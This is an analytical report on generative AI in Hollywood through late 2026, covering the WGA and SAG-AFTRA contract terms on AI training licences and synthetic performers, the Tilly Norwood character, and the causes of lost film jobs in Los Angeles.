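The guild entered the 2026 talks seeking few changes to these rules. TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks* reports that the guild thought the 2023 protections had largely kept up with the technology. Its one big concern was licensing, for which August wanted a guaranteed payment. Talks on licensing stalled fairly quickly, especially after the collapse of Disney's agreement with OpenAI, which had been the guild's best example of a studio preparing to license its work to an AI company.

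The new contract runs from May 2, 2026 to May 1, 2030 and keeps all of the 2023 terms. Companies must now also give the guild written notice of certain training licences. Under the signed text, the guild can then ask to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any" (WGA, 2026). The company must attend the meeting but does not have to pay writers. The directors' 2026 agreement also requires openness about such licences, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, and the actors have a parallel clause.

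The guild used most of its bargaining power on health insurance. The industry had shrunk, so fewer working writers supported the health fund, and medical costs were rising fast. The contract should bring the fund at least $321 million more over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. Employers now contribute 16.25% of a writer's covered pay, so the fund would lose $16,250 in contributions if a studio replaced a $100,000 writing job with software.

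Members approved the deal by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38%, according to WGA (2026). About 9,000 members voted in 2023, nearly twice as many, according to Screen Daily. The low turnout weakens the result as evidence of enthusiasm, and members were voting on the whole package, not just the AI terms.

The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI. It described the contract's length as a notable concession to the studios, which normally get three years without the threat of a writers' strike. This time they got four, after asking for five. The contract leaves pay for AI training unsettled for that period, which is a long time given that the Sora app opened and closed in about seven months.

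### Which licences require notice

A company has to notify the guild only if a licence meets all of these conditions:

- It goes to an outside party that is not affiliated with the company.
- The company receives compensation for it.
- It covers literary material written under the guild's contract.
- It allows the licensee to train a commercial AI system that the public can use, for the purpose of creating new outputs.

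On a plain reading, most of the AI arrangements that studios have announced would not qualify:

| Arrangement | Would it require notice? |
|---|---|
| Lionsgate's custom model from Runway | No, because only Lionsgate could use it |
| Amazon's Project Nara | No, because Amazon trains the platform itself |
| Disney's models with Adobe | Probably not, if only Disney uses them |
| Disney's abandoned licence to OpenAI | Unclear, because it covered characters and Disney was the one investing money |
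| A paid licence of scripts to train a public chatbot | Yes |

Studios will have to notify the guild of sales to AI companies, but they can train their own models on scripts without giving notice. Executives wanted to keep that right in 2023. A studio's own model could help produce the drafts and outlines that writers now write. The guild can still ask about such training at the twice-yearly meetings.

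The third condition could lead to a dispute. The guild tells members that the clause covers both scripts and the films and programmes based on them, but the contract refers only to "literary material". A company training a video model mainly wants the finished film. A studio might argue that licensing its films is not licensing the scripts, and the guild would presumably reply that the films contain the scripts' dialogue.

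### Since the contract took effect

The guild does not appear to have announced any notice, licence or formal dispute under the new clause. Its list of recent action on AI, updated on November 13, 2026, consists of court briefs, letters and support for legislation. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that no studio has sold a licence, because the contract lets the companies insist on confidentiality when they discuss one.

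The guild is also trying to keep unsold work away from AI. It advises members to refuse AI transcription of pitch meetings because, it says, a transcript gives the company free written material. In October its eastern branch made a deal with Cloak, whose software scrambles a document so that most AI models can't read it but people can. Members get it free, and non-members can add it for $10 when they register a script (Phillips, in *Writers Guild East Inks Deal With AI-Shielding Software Company*). The software may protect a script on its way to an agent or producer, but it can't remove older scripts from models that companies have already trained, and a studio that buys a script will want an unscrambled copy.

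### Kathleen Kennedy's group

The producer Kathleen Kennedy, who ran Lucasfilm until January 2026, has tried to get film-makers and technology companies to agree on terms outside contract talks. She and Susan Ruskin, the dean of the American Film Institute, began holding private meetings in November 2023. Rushfield (2026), who attended the meetings, writes in *First Look* that the participants included Oscar-winning film-makers, actors, studio executives and Silicon Valley figures, but he could not publish the full list. Those named include the artist Refik Anadol and Mira Lane, a vice president at Google.

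After an event with 120 participants in August 2026, the group published a framework called *Human Generative Workflows*. It argues that "AI" is too broad a term to be useful and divides the technology into three types, which magpie.ae summarises:

| Type | Examples | Copyright, according to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Utility techniques and embedded AI | Removing noise, raising resolution, tracing around actors | Protected |
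| Human generative workflows | An artist directs each step and adapts a model to original artwork | Protected |
| Machine-generative | Prompts produce a story, voice or performance in place of human work | Probably not protected |

The group's example of the middle type is *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, an animated short by Connie He that premiered at Sundance in January. Its makers further trained a Google image model on their own artwork and repeatedly revised the results. The group hopes studios and unions will use these categories when negotiating contracts and credits.

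Separating noise removal from a generated performance is sensible, but the categories measure artistic control, not employment. An effects company could cut its staff by 90% and its work would still count as a human generative workflow if the remaining artists directed every shot. Training a model further on an artist's own drawings also doesn't settle who should be paid for the original training material. The group is also more confident about copyright than the US Copyright Office's rules justify.

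The framework does not fit screenwriting well. If a writer generates most of a script from prompts with the studio's consent, Article 72 treats the script as the writer's own literary material. Under the framework, the same script would probably count as machine-generative, and it would be doubtful that anyone could own it. A studio can avoid this problem by refusing consent, which Article 72 allows when using AI might weaken the studio's copyright.

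Kennedy herself has reservations about the technology. At a Runway summit in 2026, she told Valenzuela that "taste is so fundamental to the process of creating things" (Fantha Tracks' *Kathleen Kennedy on the shortfalls of AI*). The main objection from magpie.ae is that film-makers will not decide how Hollywood uses AI, and even the studios might not. The framework is voluntary, and no union appears to have adopted it.

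## Actors: Tilly Norwood and the 2026 rules on synthetic performers

A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that looks like a real person but is not a copy of any identifiable one. A studio that uses one may not need an actor for the role, whereas a studio that generates a script with AI will usually still hire a writer to fix it. Actors could therefore gain less than writers if more films are made. If synthetic performers filled a third of all roles, studios would have to make 1.5 times as many films to offer human actors the same number of parts.

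The best-known synthetic performer is Tilly Norwood, which the London company Particle6 presented at an industry conference in Zurich in September 2025. SAG-AFTRA condemned the idea within days and negotiated new limits on synthetic performers in its 2026 contract with the studios.

### Who made Tilly Norwood

Eline van der Velden, the founder of Particle6, is a Dutch producer and former actress who also studied physics. Her studio worked through about 2,000 versions of the character, according to The Washington Times (2026). Norwood first appeared in July 2025 in *AI Commissioner*, an AI-generated short film with a script by ChatGPT, as Hume (2025) notes in *Would you watch a film with an AI actor?*

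Van der Velden said in Zurich that talent agencies were interested in representing the character. *Hollywood erupts as talent agents circle ‘AI actor’ Tilly Norwood* (Smith, 2025) describes the anger that followed. Van der Velden was also promoting Xicoia, a Particle6 offshoot that would manage digital characters and make money from them. Comics Beat quotes her prediction that the next cultural icons would be synthetic "stars who never tire, never age", and reports that Xicoia planned more than 40 characters.

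Particle6 has since added a version of Norwood that can hold conversations. Edwards (2026), in *AI actress Tilly Norwood hints that she can tell lies*, explains that its personality comes from a 15-page prompt that works with any of the major language models. Van der Velden refined the prompt over thousands of attempts. When Edwards interviewed the chatbot at a conference in Lisbon, it identified his location from a logo behind him, but it also offered to do "a very good read of a person in their grave". He thought actors could take some comfort from such mistakes. But these mistakes are weak evidence about films, because a chatbot has to answer immediately, while a film-maker can write the lines and regenerate a scene until it looks right.

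### The union's complaint and the maker's defence

On September 30, 2025, SAG-AFTRA said that Norwood was "not an actor" but the output of a program trained on the work of countless performers (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood*). It accused the technology's makers of "using stolen performances to put actors out of work". The models behind Norwood very probably were trained on footage of actors, but whether that amounts to theft is still in dispute. Because the character doesn't copy any one performer, no single actor has an obvious claim.

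Van der Velden replied that Norwood "represents experimentation, not substitution", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Generated Actress Draws a Rebuke From Actors Union* (2025). She later called the character "my Mickey Mouse" in an interview with Priestley, *Tilly is my Mickey Mouse*. The comparison makes commercial sense, since the owner of a popular character can earn money from it for decades without paying a star. It is a weaker defence against the charge of substitution, because a human actor could play a young woman like Norwood but not a cartoon mouse.

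Particle6's website *Tilly Norwood* now presents the character as "an awareness project" that shows people what AI can do and why it needs rules on consent, credit and disclosure. The site also sells Tilly hats and anti-Tilly hats at £18 each. The original plan was to create 40 AI stars. Van der Velden may have changed her mind, or she may have found that people are less hostile to a warning about AI than to an AI talent agency.

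She also argues, as the investors do, that AI creates jobs. In July 2026 she said that her small team had grown sixfold since she turned to AI, and that her new hires included actors (CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*). As with the company behind *Critterz*, growth at one small AI studio is poor evidence about total employment. For example, a team that grew from 5 people to 30 would have added 25 jobs, while a single television series can employ hundreds of actors.

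### What work Norwood has had

The agents' interest does not appear to have led to a part at any other studio. Norwood's 2026 credits are an audition tape, a music video and conference appearances. film.at's *KI-Figur Tilly Norwood erhält eigenen Film „Misaligned“* (2026) dates the video, "Take the Lead", to March.

In July, Particle6 announced that Norwood would star in *Misaligned*, a feature it is making almost entirely with AI. The company stressed that writers, technicians and actors would have essential roles in the production, according to Oman Observer's *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film* (2026). The film is still in development and has no release date.

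Norwood will play an AI character who knows human life stories but has not lived one. The casting is shrewd because audiences may forgive an artificial performance when the character is artificial too, and no human actor is an obvious fit for the part. It also makes the film a poor test of whether audiences would accept a synthetic performer playing an ordinary person.

### The "Tilly tax"

Before the 2026 talks, people in the industry expected SAG-AFTRA to propose what soon became known as the Tilly tax. A production that used a synthetic performer would pay a union compensation fund what it would have paid a member to play the role.

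Suppose that a role takes ten days and the actor earns $1,200 a day. The production also spends $300 a day on the actor's travel, costumes and make-up, and generating the same performance would cost $200 a day. All of these figures are invented:

| | Human actor | Synthetic, no payment | Synthetic, with the Tilly tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor's fee | $12,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Travel, costumes and make-up | $3,000 | $0 | $0 |
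| Generating the performance | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Payment to the fund | $0 | $0 | $12,000 |
| Total | $15,000 | $2,000 | $14,000 |
| Producer's saving | | $13,000 | $1,000 |

The payment removes $12,000 of the $13,000 saving. If generating the performance cost more than $3,000, the producer would lose money by using the synthetic performer. A producer might still want one for a part that no human could play, but would have little reason to use one just to avoid paying an actor.

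The tax would protect jobs only by discouraging producers from using synthetic performers. If a producer used one anyway and paid the tax, the money would go to the fund and the actor would still be out of work. The two sides would also have to agree on what a human would have earned. If the payment matched the union minimum, it would do little to stop a studio from replacing a well-known actor who charges 50 times as much.

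TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* cites two studio sources who called the payment a non-starter because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The studios have long resisted contract terms for technology they have not yet used. But the payment would have cost them nothing if they had no plans to use synthetic performers, so they probably wanted to keep that option open. They may also have worried that writers, animators and effects artists could then ask for the same payment.

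### The terms that the studios accepted

SAG-AFTRA began negotiating in February 2026 and reached a tentative deal on May 2, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios*. The contract runs from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030.

Producers already had to notify the union and bargain before using a synthetic performer, as SAG-AFTRA reminded them during the argument over Norwood (The A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA says AI "actor" Tilly Norwood is nothing of the sort*). The new contract adds a standard that they have to meet and a penalty if they break the rules. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) gives the main terms:

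1. Producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances", and agree that human performers will continue to do the work that the contract covers.
2. They do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role that a human would otherwise play, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film.
3. They must show that value in comparison with a digital replica of a real actor, as well as with the actor in person.
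4. They must follow a strict schedule for notice and bargaining.
5. If a producer violates these terms, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the human performer would have earned.

The second term states an intention, which is weaker than a promise. But the fifth term applies to the second, so a producer cannot simply ignore it.

The third term is the union's best protection. Producers usually justify synthetic performers by pointing to things a human cannot do, such as a fall that would kill a stunt performer. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that the union would then ask why a replica of one of its members could not do the same. He sees "very little distinction" between what the two can do. The main difference is that a real person must consent to the replica and be paid for it.

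If he is right, a synthetic performer's main advantages over a replica are that it is cheaper and that nobody can refuse permission. The contract does not define "significant additional value", so an arbitrator may have to decide whether saving money counts. The union would presumably argue that a lower budget benefits the producer but not the film, and a producer could answer that the savings paid for better scenes.

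A producer might also argue that the clause does not apply, because it covers roles that a human "would otherwise" play. Jon Erwin said his AI-assisted series *Moses* would never have been made without the technology. On that reasoning, a film that is affordable only with a synthetic cast takes no role from anyone. The argument would be hard to disprove, and the clause would have little effect if arbitrators accepted it from every producer with a small budget.

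The definition of a synthetic performer leaves another gap because it excludes characters voiced by a real person. In the invented example, a producer could generate the character's face and body and pay an actor $1,200 to record the lines in one day. The clause would not cover the character, the production would cost $3,200 instead of $15,000, and the actor would earn 90% less.

### Digital replicas

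Under the 2023 contract, the studio owns the material from which it makes a digital replica but generally needs the performer's consent to use it, and in most cases has to pay again, as SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) explains. The 2026 contract closes several gaps in those rules:

| Subject | Earlier position | From July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from a film's own footage, without a scan | Not explicitly covered | Same protection as a replica made from a scan |
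| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed, but only for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
| Replica that the producer did not make | Pay open to negotiation | At least the minimum rate for a day's work, plus any residuals a human performance would earn |
| Strikes | No explicit ban | No use if it needs consent and the performer could refuse to work |
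| Scanning a performer | No stated reason needed | The producer must have a business reason, but need not volunteer it |

The first change matters most in the long run. When productions had to scan an actor in a rig to make a good digital copy, the actor at least knew about it. Newer tools can work from ordinary footage, so a rule limited to scans would soon have protected very few people.

The strike rule protects the union's bargaining power, because a studio that could finish a film with replicas during a strike would have much less reason to settle.

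The contract also makes it harder for a studio to change a performance after the shoot. Producers may make some digital alterations without further consent if they stay within what was "scripted", which now means only a script the actor had received by the last day of performing the scene. A studio can no longer write new lines later and treat them as part of the original script.

The minimum payment is only one day's pay, even if the replica is used for a performance that would have taken the actor weeks. Well-known actors can negotiate more. They could also license replicas for more films than they have time to make in person, and some of that extra work would otherwise have gone to less famous actors.

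The actors got much the same clause on training licences as the writers, but theirs covers performances instead of scripts. It entitles the union to notice but doesn't guarantee payment.

### How well the rules deter producers

SAG-AFTRA's leaders expect the terms to confine synthetic performers to a few unusual cases, according to RedShark News. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that the vague wording helps because a company cannot be sure how an arbitrator will rule, and "that uncertainty is itself a deterrent".

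The size of the possible award matters as much as the uncertainty. The producer in the earlier example saves $13,000 by using a synthetic performer. Even if the union were certain to win, an award equal to the actor's $12,000 fee would leave the producer $1,000 ahead before legal costs. If the arbitrator awarded three times the fee, $36,000, the producer would expect to lose money whenever the union had more than a 36% chance of winning. The deterrent therefore depends on the right to seek more than the actor's pay, but nobody yet knows how much more an arbitrator would award.

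Crabtree-Ireland also expects bargaining and any arbitration to take about a month. A producer who has booked a stage and a crew would not delay a shoot for a month to save $13,000. The delay matters less to a studio that plans a mostly generated film from the start, because it can bargain while the script is still in development. The rules therefore deter last-minute replacements more than they deter films designed around synthetic performers, which would eliminate many more acting roles.

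Uncertainty may not protect actors for the whole four years either. If an arbitrator accepts one producer's reason for using a synthetic performer, other producers will know what to argue. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that discussing real projects as they arise would help the two sides write more concrete rules in the next contract. That approach is sensible, but actors bear the risk until then.

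Some actors wanted a ban and regard anything less as a failure by their union, according to an article excerpted in Feedbagel's *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections*. A ban would have been clearer, but the union probably could not have won one. The studios would not agree even to make a payment, and winning a ban might have required another strike when many members were short of work.

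Some members also objected to the contract's length, Media City Groove reports, because they did not want to commit for four years while AI was changing so quickly. According to SAG-AFTRA's magazine, the studios had asked for the extra year, and the union agreed after the studios improved their offer (*More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026).

### The vote and the months since

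Members approved the contract on June 4, 2026, with 91.42% in favour on a turnout of 19.25%, as Fuster (2026) reports in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. About 17.6% of eligible members therefore voted for it, and fewer than 2% voted against. The contract also included annual raises of 3% and a long-awaited merger of two pension plans, so the result is weak evidence of what members thought of the AI terms.

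SAG-AFTRA does not appear to have brought a case over a synthetic performer in the five months since the contract took effect. The studios said before the deal that they were not using synthetic performers, and five months is a short time in film production, so the lack of cases may not mean that the deterrent is working. The rules will not be properly tested until a major studio wants to cast a synthetic performer.

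The union has also extended its AI protections to other work. *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026) describes a new agreement for voice actors in television animation. Members ratified it in late October, along with a similar agreement for basic cable (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

### Who the rules leave out

Michigan Public (2025) identifies background and voice actors as the performers AI is most likely to displace. It quotes the producer Charlie Fink, who expects "a ton of synthetic actors" but not in the most prestigious films.

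The contract protects an extra whose replica a studio wants to use. A generated crowd, like the one in *Moses*, needs no replica of anyone, and it is unclear whether a face in the background counts as a "human role" under the clause on synthetic performers. Yet producers can save more by generating crowds than by generating speaking roles. If a battle scene would have needed 300 extras for two days at $200 a day, generating them avoids $120,000 in wages, ten times the fee for the speaking role in the earlier example.

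The contract also binds only the companies that sign it. A non-union producer can use a synthetic cast without notifying anyone. SAG-AFTRA can forbid its members to work for such a producer, but this has little effect if the film needs no actors. Even at the big studios, short vertical dramas for phones are a partial exception, because they come under a separate agreement that omits some of the usual terms.

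Foreign productions are harder still for the union to reach. *Misaligned* is being made in London, and a Turkish company made *Castle Walls*, the AI-generated drama on Prime Video. The contract governs how American studios make their own films and series, so they can buy finished programmes with synthetic casts from companies abroad and show them to the same audiences without having to prove that the casting added any value.

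## Jobs and filming in Hollywood since 2022

Film and television companies in Los Angeles County had an average of 92,454 payroll jobs in 2025, 36.3% fewer than at the peak in 2022, according to a county report summarised in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026). Studios took up generative AI in the same years, but most of the fall in filming came before video models were good enough to use. The other causes are easier to measure.

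### Employment

The county report puts employment in 2025 at 21.3% below its 2019 level. The two percentages imply about 117,500 jobs in 2019 and 145,000 at the peak. The county gained about 28,000 jobs during the streaming boom and then lost about 53,000. Roughly half of the loss reversed the boom's gains, and the rest took employment below its pre-pandemic level.

The decline continued into 2026. The county's motion picture and sound recording sector lost 6,700 jobs in the 12 months to May, according to state employment department figures reported by People Matters, which discusses the loss alongside studios' investment in AI. The department's count doesn't include the reasons for job losses, and the sector also covers cinemas and music studios. Duke University reports that production jobs fell by over 35% between October 2022 and February 2026.

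Payroll figures leave out many of the people who make films. The national survey of employers excludes the self-employed, and the household survey that includes them is too small for detailed analysis of one industry, as CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (2024) explains. About 29% of work in the arts, design, entertainment and media is self-employment or something similar. A freelance storyboard artist could lose half a year's work, and the figures above would not show the loss.

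CVL Economics, a consultancy, put US payroll employment in film, television and animation at about 555,000 in 2023. Los Angeles County's share of US film and television jobs fell from 35% to 27% during that year, according to an Otis College study that LAist reported. The share could have fallen that far without any jobs moving to other cities. If Los Angeles started the year with 35 of every 100 jobs and lost 11 of them, while the 65 elsewhere remained, its share would drop to 27%. The strikes of 2023 probably account for much of the change, and a co-author of the study said that no single rival hub was gaining the work.

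### Days of filming

FilmLA, the nonprofit that coordinates filming permits in the Los Angeles area, measures filming in "shoot days". A shoot day is one crew's permission to film at one or more locations within 24 hours, according to Los Angeles Business Journal's *State Incentives Help Drive Increase in Location Filming*. FilmLA's count excludes work on studio lots and soundstages.

| Period | Shoot days | Change on a year earlier |
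|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 36,792 | down 2% |
| 2023 | 24,873 | down 32% |
| 2024 | 23,480 | down 6% |
| 2025 | 19,694 | down 16% |
| January–March 2026 | 5,121 | down 3% |
| April–June 2026 | 4,711 | down 13% |
| July–September 2026 | 4,171 | down 5% |

About 70% of the fall between 2022 and 2025 came in 2023. Writers were on strike from May to September and actors from July to November, so scripted filming stopped for much of the year. OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024 and released it that December. Earlier video models produced only a few seconds of unreliable footage, so no studio could have replaced a crew with them.

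The strikes do not explain why filming never recovered. Filming fell 16% in 2025, two years after the strikes ended, according to FilmLA's *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum*. It fell further in the third quarter of 2026, to nearly 29% below the five-year average for that quarter, according to *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* (Fuster, 2026).

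Shoot days are a rough guide to employment because a day on a reality show with a small crew counts the same as a day on a drama with hundreds of people. *Los Angeles On-Location Production Sinks 12% Despite New Tax Credits* (Fuster, 2026) reports that the fall in the second quarter of 2026 came largely from reality television leaving the area, while television dramas, which employ far more people, held up. Employment may therefore have fallen less than filming did that quarter.

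Jon Erwin filmed *Moses* on a soundstage, with AI-generated settings in place of real ones. If more producers work this way, FilmLA's count will fall even if crews stay as large as before, because the count excludes soundstage filming.

### Series, films and writers

US companies made 260 streaming series in 2019, 539 in 2022 and 414 in 2025, according to the county report. Los Angeles County's share fell from 34.6% in 2019 to 23.6% in 2025. The county therefore probably had about 98 streaming series in 2025, slightly more than the roughly 90 it had in 2019, before the boom. It would have had about 143 if it had kept its 2019 share. Many streaming seasons are short, so the same number of series can mean fewer weeks of work.

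The television network FX counted 599 scripted series across all US channels and services in 2022 and 516 in 2023. Theatrical film production in Los Angeles County fell by 52% between 2019 and 2025.

Television writing jobs also fell. The WGA counted 1,819 in the 2023–24 season, 42% fewer than in the season before. Jobs for the most junior writers fell by 46%, compared with 40% for the most senior. Writers fear that AI will reduce junior jobs the most, but the season included most of the strike, and studios had been shrinking writers' rooms for years. In 2024, the first full year after the strike, 5,228 members of the guild's western branch reported earnings, still 24% fewer than in 2022.

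Official figures are of little help for effects and animation, because the government groups effects companies with other post-production services, and its count of "special effects artists and animators" includes people who work on games and advertising. Surveys measure expectations, so they are not evidence that anyone has lost a job. In a 2024 HarrisX poll cited by Cartoon Brew, 55% of entertainment workers expected AI to have a major impact on animators within two years, and 50% expected a major impact on effects artists.

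### What caused the contraction

The main causes overlap, but they began at different times:

| Cause | When it began | Evidence of its size |
|---|---|---|
| End of the streaming boom | 2022 | 125 fewer US streaming series a year by 2025 |
| Strikes | May 2023 | A 32% fall in Los Angeles filming that year |
| Filming in other states and countries | Decades ago | More than three-quarters of the county's loss of theatrical film production |
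| Mergers | Several, most recently October 2026 | A few thousand local jobs at risk from the latest |
| Usable video models | 2024 to 2025 | Not yet known |

Streaming services spent heavily during the boom to attract subscribers. In April 2022 Netflix reported that it had lost subscribers for the first time in a decade, and investors began to ask for profits instead of growth. The services then ordered fewer series, and the industry's annual total fell from 539 to 414. That decline would have reduced employment even without any change in technology.

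Filming has been moving elsewhere for much longer. Beacon Economics' *Advancing the Resilience of the Film and Television Industry In Los Angeles* (2025) describes a gradual loss of market share over decades, and other states and countries have offered producers generous tax credits to speed it up. If relocation explains at least three-quarters of the 52% fall in theatrical film production, it accounts for at least 39 percentage points, leaving at most 13 for everything that reduced the total number of films. When a film moves from Los Angeles to Budapest, Californian crews lose work without software replacing anybody.

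California responded in July 2025 by raising the annual budget for its own tax credits from $330 million to $750 million. By the third quarter of 2026, projects with the credit made up 40% of scripted location filming in Los Angeles, twice the share of a year earlier. Shoot days for television comedies rose from 79 to 193. Producers clearly respond to tax credits, although some of those shows would have filmed in Los Angeles anyway. Fuster also reports that production spending has fallen internationally, so better incentives can't bring back all the work. A year after the increase, workers interviewed for *President Trump says ‘Hollywood is dead.’* (Bushman, 2026) said they were in "a dying industry".

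Mergers mostly threaten office jobs. Thoelcke (2026), in *Hollywood Is Blaming AI for Its Job Losses. Merger Paperwork Says Otherwise*, argues that debt and merger terms explain the industry's losses better than AI does. This fits the layoffs at Skydance, which the company blames on duplication, but not the whole decline, because Skydance bought Warner only in October 2026. Hall cites an estimate that the deal puts about 2,495 jobs at risk in Greater Los Angeles. Even the county's higher figure of 4,500 is less than a tenth of the 53,000 jobs already lost.

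The timing is the best argument against blaming AI for most of the contraction, though text and image generators are exceptions because they arrived before usable video models. In December 2023, 26.1% of US film and sound recording businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used some kind of AI in the previous two weeks. Some concept artists and storyboard artists may therefore have lost work to image generators during 2023.

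Expectations about AI can also eliminate jobs before the tools are ready. In February 2024, the producer Tyler Perry halted an $800 million expansion of his Atlanta studio after seeing what Sora could do. If others quietly did the same, AI reduced investment before it replaced any labour on a film. But Perry's decision also came after the worst fall in filming.

### The forecast of 204,000 affected jobs

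In January 2024, CVL Economics projected that generative AI would "disrupt" 203,800 US entertainment jobs by 2026. The Animation Guild, the Concept Art Association and the Human Artistry Campaign were among the groups that commissioned the research (Los Angeles Times, 2024). These groups advocate for artists, and the guild was about to negotiate a contract, so they had an interest in a high estimate.

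However, the 300 people CVL surveyed between November 17 and December 22, 2023, were all senior executives or middle managers. They worked in six industries: film, television and animation; music; games; streaming and social networks; broadcasting; and publishing. CVL asked them how their companies used generative AI, which tasks and jobs it would change, and what benefits and problems they expected.

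Film, television and animation accounted for 118,500 of the affected jobs, or 21.4% of the industry's payroll jobs. About a third of the industry's leaders expected AI to displace sound editors and 3D modellers within three years, and about a quarter named compositors, who combine the layers of an effects shot. Only around 15% named animators or storyboard artists, which is hard to reconcile with Jeffrey Katzenberg's forecast for animation.

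CVL estimated the total by combining earlier research on which occupations' tasks AI could perform with what the executives expected, not by adding up planned job cuts. A job counted as disrupted if AI consolidated, replaced or eliminated a significant number of its tasks. A compositor who lets software trace around the actors and spends the time on lighting could therefore keep a job that counts as disrupted. Confusingly, CVL also calls these jobs "displaced".

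Three-quarters of the survey's respondents also said that generative AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division. This result deserves even more caution, because only 25% had a programme in place and another 47% were planning one or just starting. Some employees surely used ChatGPT without a formal programme, but this is unlikely to have removed jobs at so many companies within about a year. Many respondents were probably describing what they expected to happen.

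CVL's forecast period ends this month. Los Angeles County alone has lost about 53,000 film and television jobs since 2022, more than the 39,500 that CVL expected AI to affect across California. Many of those jobs were lost before the survey, and most of the known causes are unrelated to AI, so the losses do not confirm the forecast.

Whether CVL was right depends on what "disrupted" means. AI may well have changed a significant number of tasks in a fifth of film and television jobs, given that Netflix's partners have used it in roughly 300 titles in half a year, but there is no good evidence that it has eliminated a fifth of the jobs. Several executives told McKinsey for its January 2026 report that the output was not yet good enough to cause meaningful disruption. The forecast also left out freelancers, who may have lost more work than permanent staff.

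### New jobs in AI

Most executives in the CVL survey said that AI had already created new job titles at their companies. The best recent evidence is a count by the Los Angeles Times, published in July 2026 as *Hollywood's AI hiring is real*. The newspaper collected the job advertisements of seven large studios and streaming companies in late June. Nearly 30 of about 250 openings concerned AI, according to *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood* (Bahamonde, 2026).

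The job advertisements suggest the companies want different things from AI. Disney, Netflix and Amazon were recruiting people to use it in effects, animation, sound and dubbing. Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros. and Sony mainly wanted it for marketing, distribution and audience research. None of the openings was for building AI that writes scripts or creates actors, according to Slashdot's *Hollywood Fights AI In Public While Quietly Building It Into Movies*. By contrast, about a third of CVL's respondents in 2023 expected to use AI for each of those two purposes. The union contracts may partly explain the lack of such openings, though a studio could also buy these tools from a vendor without hiring anyone.

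Most of the jobs require qualifications that a laid-off camera assistant does not have. Disney sought researchers with doctorates to study computer graphics and AI for its own films and Pixar's. Its effects company, Industrial Light & Magic, wanted supervisors to develop new ways of working, and Skywalker Sound wanted people to build models that separate or transform voices. Three of Disney's openings were in "content security", which includes protecting its films from unauthorised copying. Netflix advertised for a "Manager, Generative Workflows", a position that did not exist a year earlier, according to TechFeed. An experienced effects supervisor could reasonably apply for some of these jobs, but the advertisements do not show who gets them.

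The number of jobs is also small. If the seven companies filled 30 such jobs every month, they would hire 360 people a year. Los Angeles County lost 6,700 film and music jobs in the year to May, so even if all the new jobs were in the county, they would replace about 5% of those lost. The share of openings is also a poor measure of a workforce, because a studio that has stopped hiring for other roles will have a high share of AI openings even if it employs few AI specialists.

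Small AI companies may have created more jobs than the traditional studios. Nearly 100 AI studios were operating in Hollywood by mid-2025, according to a New York Magazine report summarised in Slashdot's *Hollywood Already Uses Generative AI (And Is Hiding It)*. If each employed 20 people, they would provide about 2,000 jobs. That is several times the traditional studios' likely hiring, but less than 4% of the jobs the county has lost.

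Some of the new work is in advertising, where there are fewer obstacles to using generated footage than in feature films. Framestore, a large effects company, advertised in October 2026 for a freelance "AI Creative Specialist" in Los Angeles at $400 to $900 a day, according to Open Assignments' *Freelance*. At $650 a day, the middle of that range, a freelancer who found 150 days of work would earn $97,500 a year. Chmielewski describes a woman named Molnar who took courses at Curious Refuge, an online school for AI film-making, and now makes promotional videos with AI. "AI genuinely changed my life," she said.

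Other film workers earn money by training AI models. *As Hollywood jobs dry up, workers are quietly training AI models* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that writers, editors and executives take these jobs to make ends meet, and that the pay is unstable and the work chaotic. AI created these jobs, but they are very different from the creative careers that investors promise. The work may also help build tools that later replace the people doing it.

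Low-budget films may be helping Los Angeles. Hall reports that the county had 12.3% of US wide releases costing less than $20 million in 2022–2025, up from 8.3% in the previous three years. Its share did not grow in any other budget category. If AI makes more films possible at that price, local crews could benefit. But most of the rise came too early for AI to have caused it, and a larger share doesn't necessarily mean more films.

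### How to measure AI's effect

A fall in total employment mixes every cause together. A better method compares occupations that AI can partly replace with occupations that it can't, at the same companies and over the same period. Strikes and cancelled series should hit both groups, so a larger fall in the exposed group is evidence of AI's effect. The figures below are invented:

| | 2022 | 2026 | Change |
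|---|---|---|---|
| Films made | 100 | 70 | down 30% |
| Days of work for hairstylists | 1,000 | 700 | down 30% |
| Days of work for storyboard artists | 1,000 | 550 | down 45% |

Hairstylists lost work only because the companies made fewer films. Storyboard artists lost work for that reason too, but they also worked 21% fewer days per film, down from 10 to 7.9.

Even if storyboard artists fared worse than hairstylists, AI might not be the reason, because companies could have sent storyboards to cheaper artists abroad. A researcher would want to check that the two occupations followed similar trends before 2023, and that the gap is widest at companies that adopted AI tools early. Hairstylists are also somewhat exposed to AI, because productions don't need them for AI-generated extras.

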